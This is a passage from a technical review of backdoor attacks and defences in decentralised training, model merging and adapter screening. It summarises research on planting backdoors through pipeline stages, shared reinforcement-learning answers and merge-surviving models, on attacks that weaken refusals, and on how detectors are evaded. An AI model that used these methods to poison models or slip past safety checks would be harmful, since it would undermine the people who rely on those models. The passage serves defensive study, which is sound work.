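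The nodes share the phrases they find, but each node runs the movability test itself, so dishonest nodes can't outvote an honest one. A node rejects any adapter that fails either test and stops using adapters from a neighbour whose adapters fail repeatedly.

### How well CHORUS works

The table gives the ranges over two models and two datasets. AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates, normally runs on a server. Biswas and colleagues adapted it so that each node could check its neighbours' updates.

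| Defence | ASR, attacker's neighbours | Attacker's adapters rejected | Honest adapters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48–63% | None | None |
| AlignIns | 0.2–23% | 75–97% | 34–37% |
| CHORUS | 0–2.2% | 100% | 0.1–4.7% |

AlignIns rejects so many honest adapters partly because its default cut-off is one standard deviation from the median. The most distant value in any group is at least that far away, so a node rejects at least one adapter in almost every round, even if all its neighbours are honest. A looser cut-off would keep more honest adapters but might let through more of the attacker's.

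CHORUS needs both of its tests. Alone, the probe test caught 90% of the attacker's adapters and the movability test caught 92%. The probe test becomes less effective as the backdoor becomes established, while the movability test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. In one run, the attacker also trained its adapter to pass the probe test. The adapter passed by round 15 but still failed the movability test. Biswas and colleagues don't report results for an attacker that trained its adapter to pass both.

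The cut-off of 0.1 also leaves little margin. The lowest ratio for an honest adapter was 0.110, so another model or dataset could produce more false alarms. Screening made training take three to four times as long.

One of CHORUS's two larger limits is that Biswas and colleagues tested it only on refusal backdoors, and the probe test counts only refusals. A backdoor that recommends a product or writes insecure code wouldn't raise that count. The movability test might extend to other fixed phrases, but probably not to a backdoor whose output changes with the question.

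CHORUS also needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, so a node with three neighbours can have only one attacker among them. In the tests with two and three attackers, the attackers were placed so that no honest node was next to more than one. The tests therefore reached this limit but never exceeded it. If anyone can open accounts and choose where to connect, attackers can surround a node with their own accounts. This makes CHORUS better suited to a group of known organisations than to an open network.

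### Pipelines that exchange activations

When a model is too large for one contributor's computer, a group can use pipeline parallelism, which splits the model into stages of several layers each. Each computer holds one stage and passes its activations, the numbers its layers produce, to the next. Each contributor directly controls part of the model, and if nobody else holds a copy of that stage, the group has no other updates to average or compare with theirs.

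*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls one stage of a model can plant a backdoor. The researchers split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, while the participants fine-tuned the model on financial conversations. The trigger cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 80% to 6%. The model's loss on its financial task hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. The researchers tested one small model and no defences.

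*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) is a defence for pipelines, although it was designed to stop sabotage. It places trusted verifier computers between the stages. Several contributors hold copies of each stage, and each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients they send. It flags a contributor whose numbers are unusually far from that average, and bans one who does this repeatedly. In tests on models of up to four billion parameters with up to 176 contributors, it usually identified attackers accurately.

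The attacks in these tests included sending random numbers, reversing signs and repeating old values, all of which disrupt training. Weaker attacks sometimes escaped detection, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider acceptable because such attacks barely affect convergence. That reasoning doesn't cover backdoors, which can leave the loss almost unchanged. A running average also adapts to slow changes, so a contributor who altered a stage gradually might never be detected. Neither team tested SENTINEL against the attack by Ersoy and colleagues.

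SENTINEL also assumes that honest contributors hold the first and last stages, and that attackers are a minority within every stage. Suppose there are 16 stages with eight contributors in each. Four attackers in the same stage would break the second assumption, although they make up only 3% of the 128 contributors. If a project assigns stages at random, attackers are less likely to end up together.

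### Shared reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions and learns from rewards for good answers. Contributors can divide the work by generating answers separately and exchanging them as text. An attacker doesn't need to change anyone else's weights directly, because the other contributors train on the attacker's answers.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

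$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose three of twelve answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones −0.58. If the attacker supplied the three correct answers and included an unrelated phrase in each, training would reinforce the phrase as strongly as the mathematics. The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, so the phrase doesn't lower it.

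In the main tests, one of four contributors was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues tried two filters. One rejects an answer if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point under the node's own model. The other uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to evaluate each answer.

| Planted behaviour | Result without a filter | Likelihood filter | Judge model |
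|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% of honest models' answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Treating 2 and 2 as making 5 | About 90% | Did not stop it | Stopped it after about 50 rounds |
| Loading an attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than double the length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The fixed phrase appeared in almost all answers within about 40 rounds. The likelihood filter missed the false sum because "5" is a plausible token after a sum, and it missed the long answers because the model itself had written them. A length limit would help against the long answers, but it has to suit the task.

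The judge model also accepted only 75% of good answers. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of them, but it accepted 37% of the answers with the planted phrase, compared with 4% for the smaller judge. None of the attackers tried to fool the filters.

Most of these attacks were not backdoors, because they had no trigger and anyone reading the answers could notice them. The false sum is the closest to a backdoor, since it appears only when a problem requires adding or multiplying 2 and 2. An attacker who can choose which questions to answer, as in that test, has more opportunity to link a behaviour to a particular subject.

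### What live open runs check

Several organisations have trained language models with contributors spread across the internet. These runs have been small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest earlier runs used about a thousandth of the compute of centralised training. Most of the runs trained models from scratch, but their organisers had to screen contributions as a fine-tuning project does.

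**Covenant-72B** mainly checked usefulness. Anyone with the hardware could join, and contributors trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Gauntlet's validator tried each sampled update $\Delta_p$ on a small batch of data $D$ and calculated

$$\text{score}_p = L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the current model and $\beta$ a small step size. A positive score means that the update improved the model. The comparison between assigned and random data also gave some evidence that the contributor had done its own training. Finally, the system rescaled the selected updates relative to their median length, so nobody could dominate by sending a huge one.

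A backdoor would probably not show in these scores. The validator's batches come from ordinary training text, which is unlikely to contain the trigger, so an update that improves the loss can also plant a backdoor. Gauntlet also lets contributors train on extra data, because it is meant to reward people who find better ways to train. An attacker could therefore add poisoned examples to the assigned data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious participants may go undetected.

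In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors only generated answers, and the team checked that they had run the right model. A trusted central cluster did the training, so no contributor could send altered weights.

With each answer, the contributor sent a record of the model's internal activations, which took 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator ran the same text through the correct model and compared the results, a method called TOPLOC. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Other checks tested whether the contributor had answered the assigned questions and whether the tokens had plausible probabilities. The system penalised and expelled contributors who failed.

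An answer written entirely by hand should fail the probability check, but a long answer with a few changed words might pass. None of the listed checks would reveal a contributor who generated many answers with the correct model and submitted only the ones that suited them. The checks also don't test what the trained model does, so they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in it. Still, INTELLECT-2 gave contributors much less opportunity to plant one than a run that accepts updates from them. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, adds no evidence about open runs because Prime Intellect, which developed both, trained it on a single cluster of 512 processors.

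Psyche, a network built by Nous Research, mainly checks that contributors have shared their results. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that randomly chosen participants, called witnesses, confirm this to a coordinating program on a blockchain. To check the computation itself, two participants would train on the same data and compare their updates. Small rounding differences build up, so the updates rarely match exactly and the comparison needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too loose, an attacker can shift its updates slightly in the same direction every time. Nous Research described a practical version of this check as an open problem. According to Lidin and colleagues, Psyche's first large run, Consilience, accepted only approved participants. That restriction probably protected the run more than the technical checks did.

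Gensyn's *Verde* needs no tolerance because its software gives identical results on different hardware. A validator could then repeat a contributor's work and require an exact match. But a match would prove only that the contributor had trained on the assigned data as instructed. If that data contained poisoned examples, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, honest contributors would produce poisoned updates and pass the check.

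## Merging finished models from strangers

Someone who merges downloaded models combines the work of contributors who never agreed on a procedure. Merging usually weakens a backdoor, because the merged model contains only a fraction of each contributor's changes. But an attacker who expects this can build a backdoor that survives merging, and the robust aggregation rules from federated learning are poorly suited to stopping it.

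### How task arithmetic, TIES and DARE combine models

Most merging methods start from task vectors, the differences between each fine-tuned model and the base model. Suppose a model has three weights, and a user merges a coding model, a Japanese-language model and an attacker's medical model, whose backdoor depends mainly on the third weight. The last three rows show the results of merging them under different rules.

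| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Japanese model | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Attacker's model | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| TIES, coefficient 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the total by one merging coefficient. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the usual coefficient for models with different skills. For the third weight, the total is −0.3 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 0.3, so merging changes that weight by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of the 1.0 the attacker wanted.

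TIES tries to stop the models from cancelling out one another's changes. It has three steps:

1. Trim. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero. If every model loses its smallest change, the vectors become (0.9, 0, −0.3), (0, 0.8, −0.4) and (0, −0.3, 1.0).
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up what remains and take the sign of the total. All three totals are positive here.
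3. Merge. For each weight, average only the values with the elected sign, then multiply by the coefficient. The averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0.

Some versions add the agreeing values instead of averaging them, which makes no difference in this example because only one value per weight has the elected sign.

Before the merge, DARE sets each change in each task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$, so that each change keeps its original value on average. With $p=0.5$, the attacker's vector might become (0.2, 0, 2.0) or (0, −0.6, 0). The user then combines the resulting vectors with task arithmetic or TIES.

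In a real model, the effect of DARE is less random than this. Suppose a backdoor consists of 4,096 weight changes of 0.001 each, which together add 4.1 to some quantity inside the network. With $p=0.9$, DARE keeps about 410 of them and multiplies each by ten, so the total is still about 4.1, give or take 0.2. DARE therefore offers little protection against a backdoor spread over many weights.

### Why robust rules fit merging badly

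The coordinate-wise median would stop the attacker in the example, since it returns −0.3 for the third weight. But it also returns 0.1 for the other two weights, where the coding model had 0.9 and the Japanese model had 0.8, so it removes most of both skills along with the backdoor. People merge models because each can do something the others can't, so a change that appears in only one model is often the one they want.

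In *BadMerging*, the average cosine similarity between the task vectors of image models for different tasks was just 0.042, so they were nearly at right angles. This makes the usual guarantee almost empty. Suppose that one of $n$ models is malicious and that the $n-1$ honest task vectors all have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Their average then has a squared length of $1/(n-1)$, and their variance is $1-1/(n-1)$. The smallest robustness coefficient any rule can have with one attacker is $1/(n-2)$, so even the best possible guarantee allows a squared error of

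$$\frac{1}{n-2}\left(1-\frac{1}{n-1}\right)=\frac{1}{n-1}$$

The error that the guarantee allows equals the squared length of the honest average, so a rule that ignored all the models and returned the base model unchanged would satisfy it, and merging more models doesn't help.

Most merges also involve few models. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three to five as common practice, which is at best just enough for Krum and too few for Bulyan. Merging happens in a single round, so defences that compare a contributor's behaviour over time, such as worker momentum, have no history to compare.

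A malicious model may not stand out from the benign models in a merge. In *RogueMerge*, the average cosine distance from each language model to the others in a merge was 0.9634 for one malicious model and between 0.9625 and 0.9798 for the benign ones. In an attempt to cluster the models, the malicious and benign groups overlapped almost completely.

People sometimes merge models fine-tuned for the same task to improve accuracy, and the theory fits these merges better. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between such models. With nine honest vectors of length 1 and a similarity of 0.55, the average has a squared length of 0.6, and the best possible guarantee with one attacker allows a squared error of only 0.05. A median or trimmed mean could make sense for this kind of merge.

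### Merging as a cure

In some circumstances, plain averaging is a good defence. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed cleaning a suspect model by merging it with others. They planted backdoors in small text classifiers by poisoning 20% of the training data, using five kinds of trigger, and then averaged the models' weights. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about 75% on average across four datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

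Their most surprising test merged six sentiment classifiers, five of which had backdoors with different triggers. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 23%. A clean model scored 18% because it also misclassifies some of the altered sentences, so little of the backdoors' effect remained. By the usual count, five of the six contributors were Byzantine, far more than any robust aggregation rule can tolerate. Averaging worked because the attackers weren't cooperating and each backdoored model contributed only a sixth of the merged weights.

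The same paper shows how the effect depends on the number of clean models in the merge. A classifier with a rare-word trigger was merged with clean models trained on film, restaurant and shopping reviews.

| Clean partners | Share of the backdoored model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One | 1/2 | 78–99.5% |
| Two | 1/3 | 22–54% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13% |

Merging with only one other model can therefore barely weaken the attack, and the result also depends on which model is chosen. The method also worked on Llama 2 and Mistral models with seven billion parameters, where it cut the attack success rate for the rare-word trigger to 7% and 5%, respectively.

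An attacker might do better by training the backdoored model for longer. When it had trained for nine passes through its data and its clean partner for three, the ASR after merging was 67%, probably because the longer training had moved its weights further. Arora and colleagues note that all the models must share a base model and do the same kind of task. That limits the method's use for people who merge models to combine different skills.

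### Backdoors made to survive a merge

*BadMerging* appeared in the same year and confirmed that ordinary backdoors rarely survive merging. The researchers merged six image classifiers, one of them backdoored. Four existing attacks had success rates of 89% to 100% before the merge. The rates afterwards were below 20% according to the paper's introduction, but its results go up to 28%.

An attack designed for merging did far better. Its success rate on the attacker's own task was between 97% and almost 100% under five merging methods, including TIES. With eight merged models instead of six, the success rate was still 93%. The merged model's accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

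An attacker could contribute a model for one task and corrupt the merged model's performance on another. In one case, the attacker contributed a model that recognises everyday objects, and the merged model then classified other traffic signs as stop signs when they carried the trigger. The traffic-sign model came from an honest contributor, so checking only the contributor who supplied the affected skill would miss the source. Attacks of this kind succeeded on 89% to almost 100% of images.

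Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models in *Merge Hijacking*. They merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which carried a backdoor designed to make the merged model answer with a fixed word. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% after merging. The new backdoor's success rate stayed between 92% and 100% under four merging methods, with about 94% under DARE, and was still 100% when they merged six models using task arithmetic.

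*RogueMerge* then tested more than 170 merged language models. The ordinary backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) again fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack built for merging reached 99% to 100% under each of the four main merging methods, including TIES. Its ASR was 84% when the honest models came from a slightly different version of the base model.

In that study, however, the *Merge Hijacking* attack scored 0%. Yuan and colleagues had merged models for short classification tasks, each trained on 500 examples. The later paper merged models for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine, each trained on 20,000 examples, and counted the backdoor as successful only if the answer contained an exact web address. The newer attack's designers also ran the older attack themselves, and may not have tuned it as carefully as Yuan and colleagues would have. So the 92%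 to 100% success rate doesn't carry over to every merge, although a stronger attack was available within a year.

*RogueMerge* also covers attacks without a trigger, including one that weakened a model's refusals. The merge included a model fine-tuned for safety, and the merged model complied with 3% of simple harmful requests when the other models were clean. With the malicious model included, it complied with 76% when merged by task arithmetic and 92% when merged by TIES.

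### What the merging coefficient explains

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Merging dilutes a backdoor, and dilution works against attackers who didn't plan for it. The reason is easiest to see in a rough linear model. Suppose the right answer leads the attacker's answer by a margin $m$. When the trigger appears, the attacker's changes push the other way with strength $p$ in the unmerged model, and merging multiplies that push by the coefficient $\lambda$. The trigger itself may also have some effect $b$ on the base model, even without the attacker's changes. The attacker's answer wins if

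$$b+\lambda p>m$$

Let $m=1$. An ordinary backdoor might have $p=2$ and $b=0$. It works in the attacker's own model, where $\lambda=1$, but fails whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Training gives an attacker no reason to push much harder than necessary, so ordinary backdoors tend to disappear at a coefficient of 0.3.

An attacker who expects a merge can make the push stronger, much like scaling up an update in federated learning. With $p=5$, the backdoor works at any coefficient above 0.2. Alternatively, the attacker can choose a trigger that already confuses the base model, which is public. With $b=0.7$ and $p=2$, a coefficient above 0.15 is enough. Pawlak and colleagues consider such weaknesses in the base model the main cause of the problem, because everyone who contributes to a merge needs access to that model.

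Real networks aren't linear, but *BadMerging* found that a triggered image's internal representation moves fairly steadily as the coefficient changes. The linear model also accounts for an awkward result in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which averaged six image models, two of them with backdoors that weren't designed for merging. Each model had a share of only one sixth, yet the average ASR on the two affected tasks was 93%. The triggers had already fooled clean models for those tasks on about a third of images, so $b$ was probably large and very little extra push was needed.

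The backdoors also spread to tasks whose models were clean. The attack success rate for reading house numbers rose from 36% in the separate clean model to 73% in the merged one.

A user could disable a backdoor by choosing a low enough coefficient, but that would also weaken the skill they downloaded the model for. In *RogueMerge*, the attacks worked at every coefficient tested between 0.25 and 0.4. *RogueMerge* notes that people rarely go as low as 0.1, because the model then contributes too little. Yuan and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their backdoor was still strong when the malicious model had a share of 0.2, and at lower shares it weakened along with the model's performance on its own task.

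### Whether TIES's sign vote protects anyone

TIES chooses the direction of each weight change by the total size of the changes in each direction, so one large change from an attacker can outweigh smaller changes from a majority of honest models. It resembles a robust rule because it discards changes in the opposite direction, but those can be the honest ones. In the three-weight example, two of the three models lowered the third weight, by 0.3 and 0.4, while the attacker raised it by 1.0, so TIES discarded both honest values. The merged weight changed by 0.30, compared with 0.09 under task arithmetic.

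Often no other model keeps a change to the same weight as the attacker's, so nothing opposes it. If three models each keep the largest 20% of their changes, and these are in unrelated places, the attacker's change is the only one at 64% ($0.8^2$) of the weights where it keeps one. With six models, the figure is still 33%. When TIES averages only the changes that have the same sign, it doesn't divide a lone change by the number of models, as a plain average would.

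The experiments don't show a consistent benefit either.

| Test | Averaging or task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, five attacks on sentiment models | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| *BadMerging*, the strongest ordinary attack | 21–25% | 5–13% |
| Yang and colleagues, two of six models backdoored | 93% | 99% |
| *RogueMerge*, an older attack adapted from image models | 13% | 26% |

TIES did clearly better only in *BadMerging*, which attributes the result to the merged model staying closer to the base model. Trimming may also remove parts of a weak backdoor. Neither explanation depends on the vote. When Arora and colleagues merged models trained on different kinds of reviews, TIES did worse than plain averaging. A maintainer has no good reason to count TIES as a security measure.

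### Defences designed for merging

Norm clipping needs the least preparation. *RogueMerge* tested it with three maximum lengths for the task vectors. The table shows each model's average performance as a percentage of the base model's.

| Maximum length | ASR | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99% | 132% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 123% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112% |

A merge of clean models scored 123%. The paper calls the performance lost to clipping prohibitive, which seems too strong for the backdoor attack. The tightest limit removes the backdoor entirely and keeps about half of a clean merge's gain. But the same limit did much less against other attacks. The merged model still complied with 30% of harmful requests and revealed its operator's hidden instructions 66% of the time. The attacker in this test also hadn't prepared for clipping.

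Yang and colleagues designed a merging method that searches for a safer set of weights by learning two masks, which select weights to reset to their base-model values. The first mask selects weights where the tasks interfere with one another. The second selects weights that react strongly to small artificial disturbances of the input, which stand in for the unknown trigger. The method needs some unlabelled examples from each task.

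It lowered the ASR by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with other merging methods, and reduced accuracy by about one point. When two of the six models were backdoored, the ASR on the affected tasks was 64%, compared with 71% for the most accurate method without a defence. On the satellite image task, it was still 86%. This improvement is not enough to justify deploying a model.

Pawlak and colleagues proposed subtracting backdoors. They define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Adding this vector to a model's weights plants the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens it. A defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, but can plant a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract that vector instead. This should help to the extent that backdoors resemble one another.

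The defender's vector has to closely resemble the attacker's, though. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, subtracting the best multiple of the defender's vector still leaves 80% of the attacker's vector by length. The subtraction also removes any useful learning the defender's vector contains.

*From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tests subtraction against a new method. The defender trains an extra model and merges it into the suspect one. The extra model learns to give the right answer for images even when their internal features have been disturbed as a trigger might disturb them. The method relies on the near-linearity described above, which means that mixing two models' weights roughly mixes their features. The defender can therefore train the extra model to suppress the backdoor over the whole range of possible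 mixtures, without knowing the best one in advance.

The table gives the results for six merged image models and two attacks designed for merging. One attack fine-tuned the whole image encoder, and the other used LoRA.

| Defence | ASR, full fine-tuning | Accuracy | ASR, LoRA | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
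| Feature-path method | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both cases and stopped only the LoRA attack. The comparison may be a little unfair, since Pawlak and colleagues mainly studied merges of models for the same task. The feature-path method lowered accuracy by four to five points. It still limited the ASR to 2.4% against an attacker who knew how it worked, compared with 80% for subtraction.

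That is the best result so far for a defence made for merging, but it comes only from image models. The defence has not yet been extended to language models, although the attacks have. The defender used 10,000 ordinary photographs to train the extra model. A language model would need an equivalent set of text that covers its many uses, and small disturbances are harder to define for words than for pixels.

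### Models that are safe alone and unsafe together

In the attacks described so far, the malicious model contains a working backdoor before the merge, so a good enough inspection could in principle find it. But MergeBackdoor, an attack from 2025, showed that several models could each appear harmless and form a backdoored model when merged. Chen and colleagues point out that the attacker had to control all of the models, which is unlikely when a user picks them from a public hub.

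In October 2026, Chen and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which a single model that seems safe on its own is merged with models the attacker doesn't control. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a related attack that weakens the refusals of merged language models.

A maintainer should therefore test the merged model itself, with the coefficients they intend to publish, because a backdoor that is inactive at one coefficient may work at another. Anyone who merges that model again should test the new result for the same reason.

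Testing the merged model will catch a general loss of refusals more easily than a secret trigger. In *RogueMerge*, a version of the attack that acted only when a trigger was present stayed within four percentage points of a clean merge on ordinary attack prompts. If a test finds a problem, the maintainer can trace it by rebuilding the model several times, leaving out a different contributor each time, to see which omission removes the problem. This takes little compute because merging needs no training.

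## Inspecting an adapter or model before accepting it

A maintainer can also examine a single adapter or model before combining it with anything else. Some tools look for signs of a backdoor in the weights, some search for the trigger, and others try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one. The detectors have made few errors on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find, but they do worse on unfamiliar kinds. If backdoors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that many of the flagged models are clean. Researchers have also proved that, for some simple models, no efficient inspection can find a well-made backdoor. Malware scanners don't detect backdoors, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware and backdoors as separate problems.

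### Classifiers that read the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for backdoors without running the model. They reason that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response, so learning it should push the weights strongly in one direction. The product $BA$ of a rank-$r$ adapter is a sum of up to $r$ separate directions of change, each with a strength called a singular value. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest, its share of the total is

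$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_r}$$

In a rank-16 adapter with sixteen equal strengths, the share is about 6%. If one strength is five times each of the others, its share is 5/20, or 25%. The method calculates this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier turns the 20 numbers into a score.

The defender needs labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters for the same base model. The researchers made 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters. They then tested each classifier on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, and none of the three classifiers made an error.

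This test was fairly easy. The backdoors had the same two types of trigger as those in the training set, and the clean adapters came from datasets the classifier had already seen. Every adapter in the main test changed only one layer, whereas adapters on a hub often change many. The test also included only 50 clean adapters, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters would have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them.

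In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to find its own patterns in the complete products $BA$. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, those products contain about a billion numbers per adapter. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters for training and testing. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% in all 11 combinations of dataset and attack in the main test, though they don't report false alarms separately. In one setting, 200 labelled adapters were enough for 100% accuracy.

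Both methods need a new classifier for a new family of base models, and the signs of a backdoor seem to vary. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that simple measures of an update's size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on one small Qwen model. In tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, size was among the least useful signs, and size alone distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones only 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

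### Backdoors the classifier has not seen

The PEFTGuard paper also tests its method on unfamiliar backdoors, using four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | The same kind | 98–100% |
| One kind | A different kind | 50–64% in 11 of 12 combinations, 95% in the other |
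| Three kinds, with an improved training method | The fourth kind | 90–95% |

Some of the classifiers that failed still tended to score backdoored adapters higher than clean ones, but had the wrong cut-off. One was only 64% accurate, although it gave the backdoored adapter the higher score in 96.5% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter. A different cut-off would have helped, but a defender can't choose it without examples of the new backdoor. Another classifier, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, was tested on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. It rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

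An attacker who knows how a detector works can evade it. In one test, altered adapters evaded PEFTGuard 65% of the time, while their backdoors still worked on 79% of triggered inputs and their ordinary accuracy was unchanged. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must give up a lot to evade detection, which doesn't fit this result very well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test their method against attackers who try to evade it.

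### Searching for the trigger

A scanner from Microsoft needs no labelled examples, only the model files and enough computing power to run the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, with 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
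2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and quite different from the normal answer, and the model's attention largely separates it from the question.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

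The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence, and in 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover all of it. On the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. ICLScan, the basis of one of the CHORUS tests, found at most 67% of the backdoors in any model family, even when the researchers gave it the exact sentence to look for.

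The range of backdoors was narrow, however. The researchers trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using only two combinations of trigger and behaviour. The last step also requires a way to score the behaviour, and the researchers used one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A hub would have to anticipate other kinds of misbehaviour and write a score for each.

The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the first step on a model whose backdoor was triggered by the input's meaning, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

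Their alternative starts from a public model that the defender believes is clean. The defender fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on other prompts and looks at where they differ most.

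One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered it, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, the difference was about four standard deviations above that average.

The result is a ranking of prompts, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and a person has to decide whether the top prompts point to a backdoor. Some of the test prompts also have to be close to the trigger's subject. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

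Other work suggests that triggers based on meaning remain hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct these triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

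Suppose that one adapter in 10,000 on a hub has a backdoor. A detector catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If the hub scans 10,000 adapters, it can expect 0.95 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, or roughly 210 false alarms for each correct one. The chance that a flagged adapter really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.02\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0047$$

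which is less than half of one percent.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean adapter in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low would require testing more than 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, but PEFTGuard's collection has only 13,300 adapters, including the backdoored ones. The three classifiers of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on 150 clean adapters in total, which is still compatible with the 2% false-alarm rate in this example.

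A second detector of the same quality would cut the 200 false alarms to four and still catch 90% of the backdoors, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. An unusual but harmless adapter could easily trigger both detectors.

The share of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many adapters on public hubs have backdoors. False alarms matter much less to someone choosing a few adapters than to a hub. A maintainer who scans five clean adapters has about a 10% chance of a false alarm and can usually pick a different adapter. A hub that blocked 200 clean uploads to stop one backdoored one would soon get complaints.

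With the same figures, an adapter that passes the scan has only about a one in 200,000 chance of containing a backdoor. This assumes that the 95% detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor the attacker used. If the detector can't recognise that kind at all, passing the scan is no evidence that the adapter is free of it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

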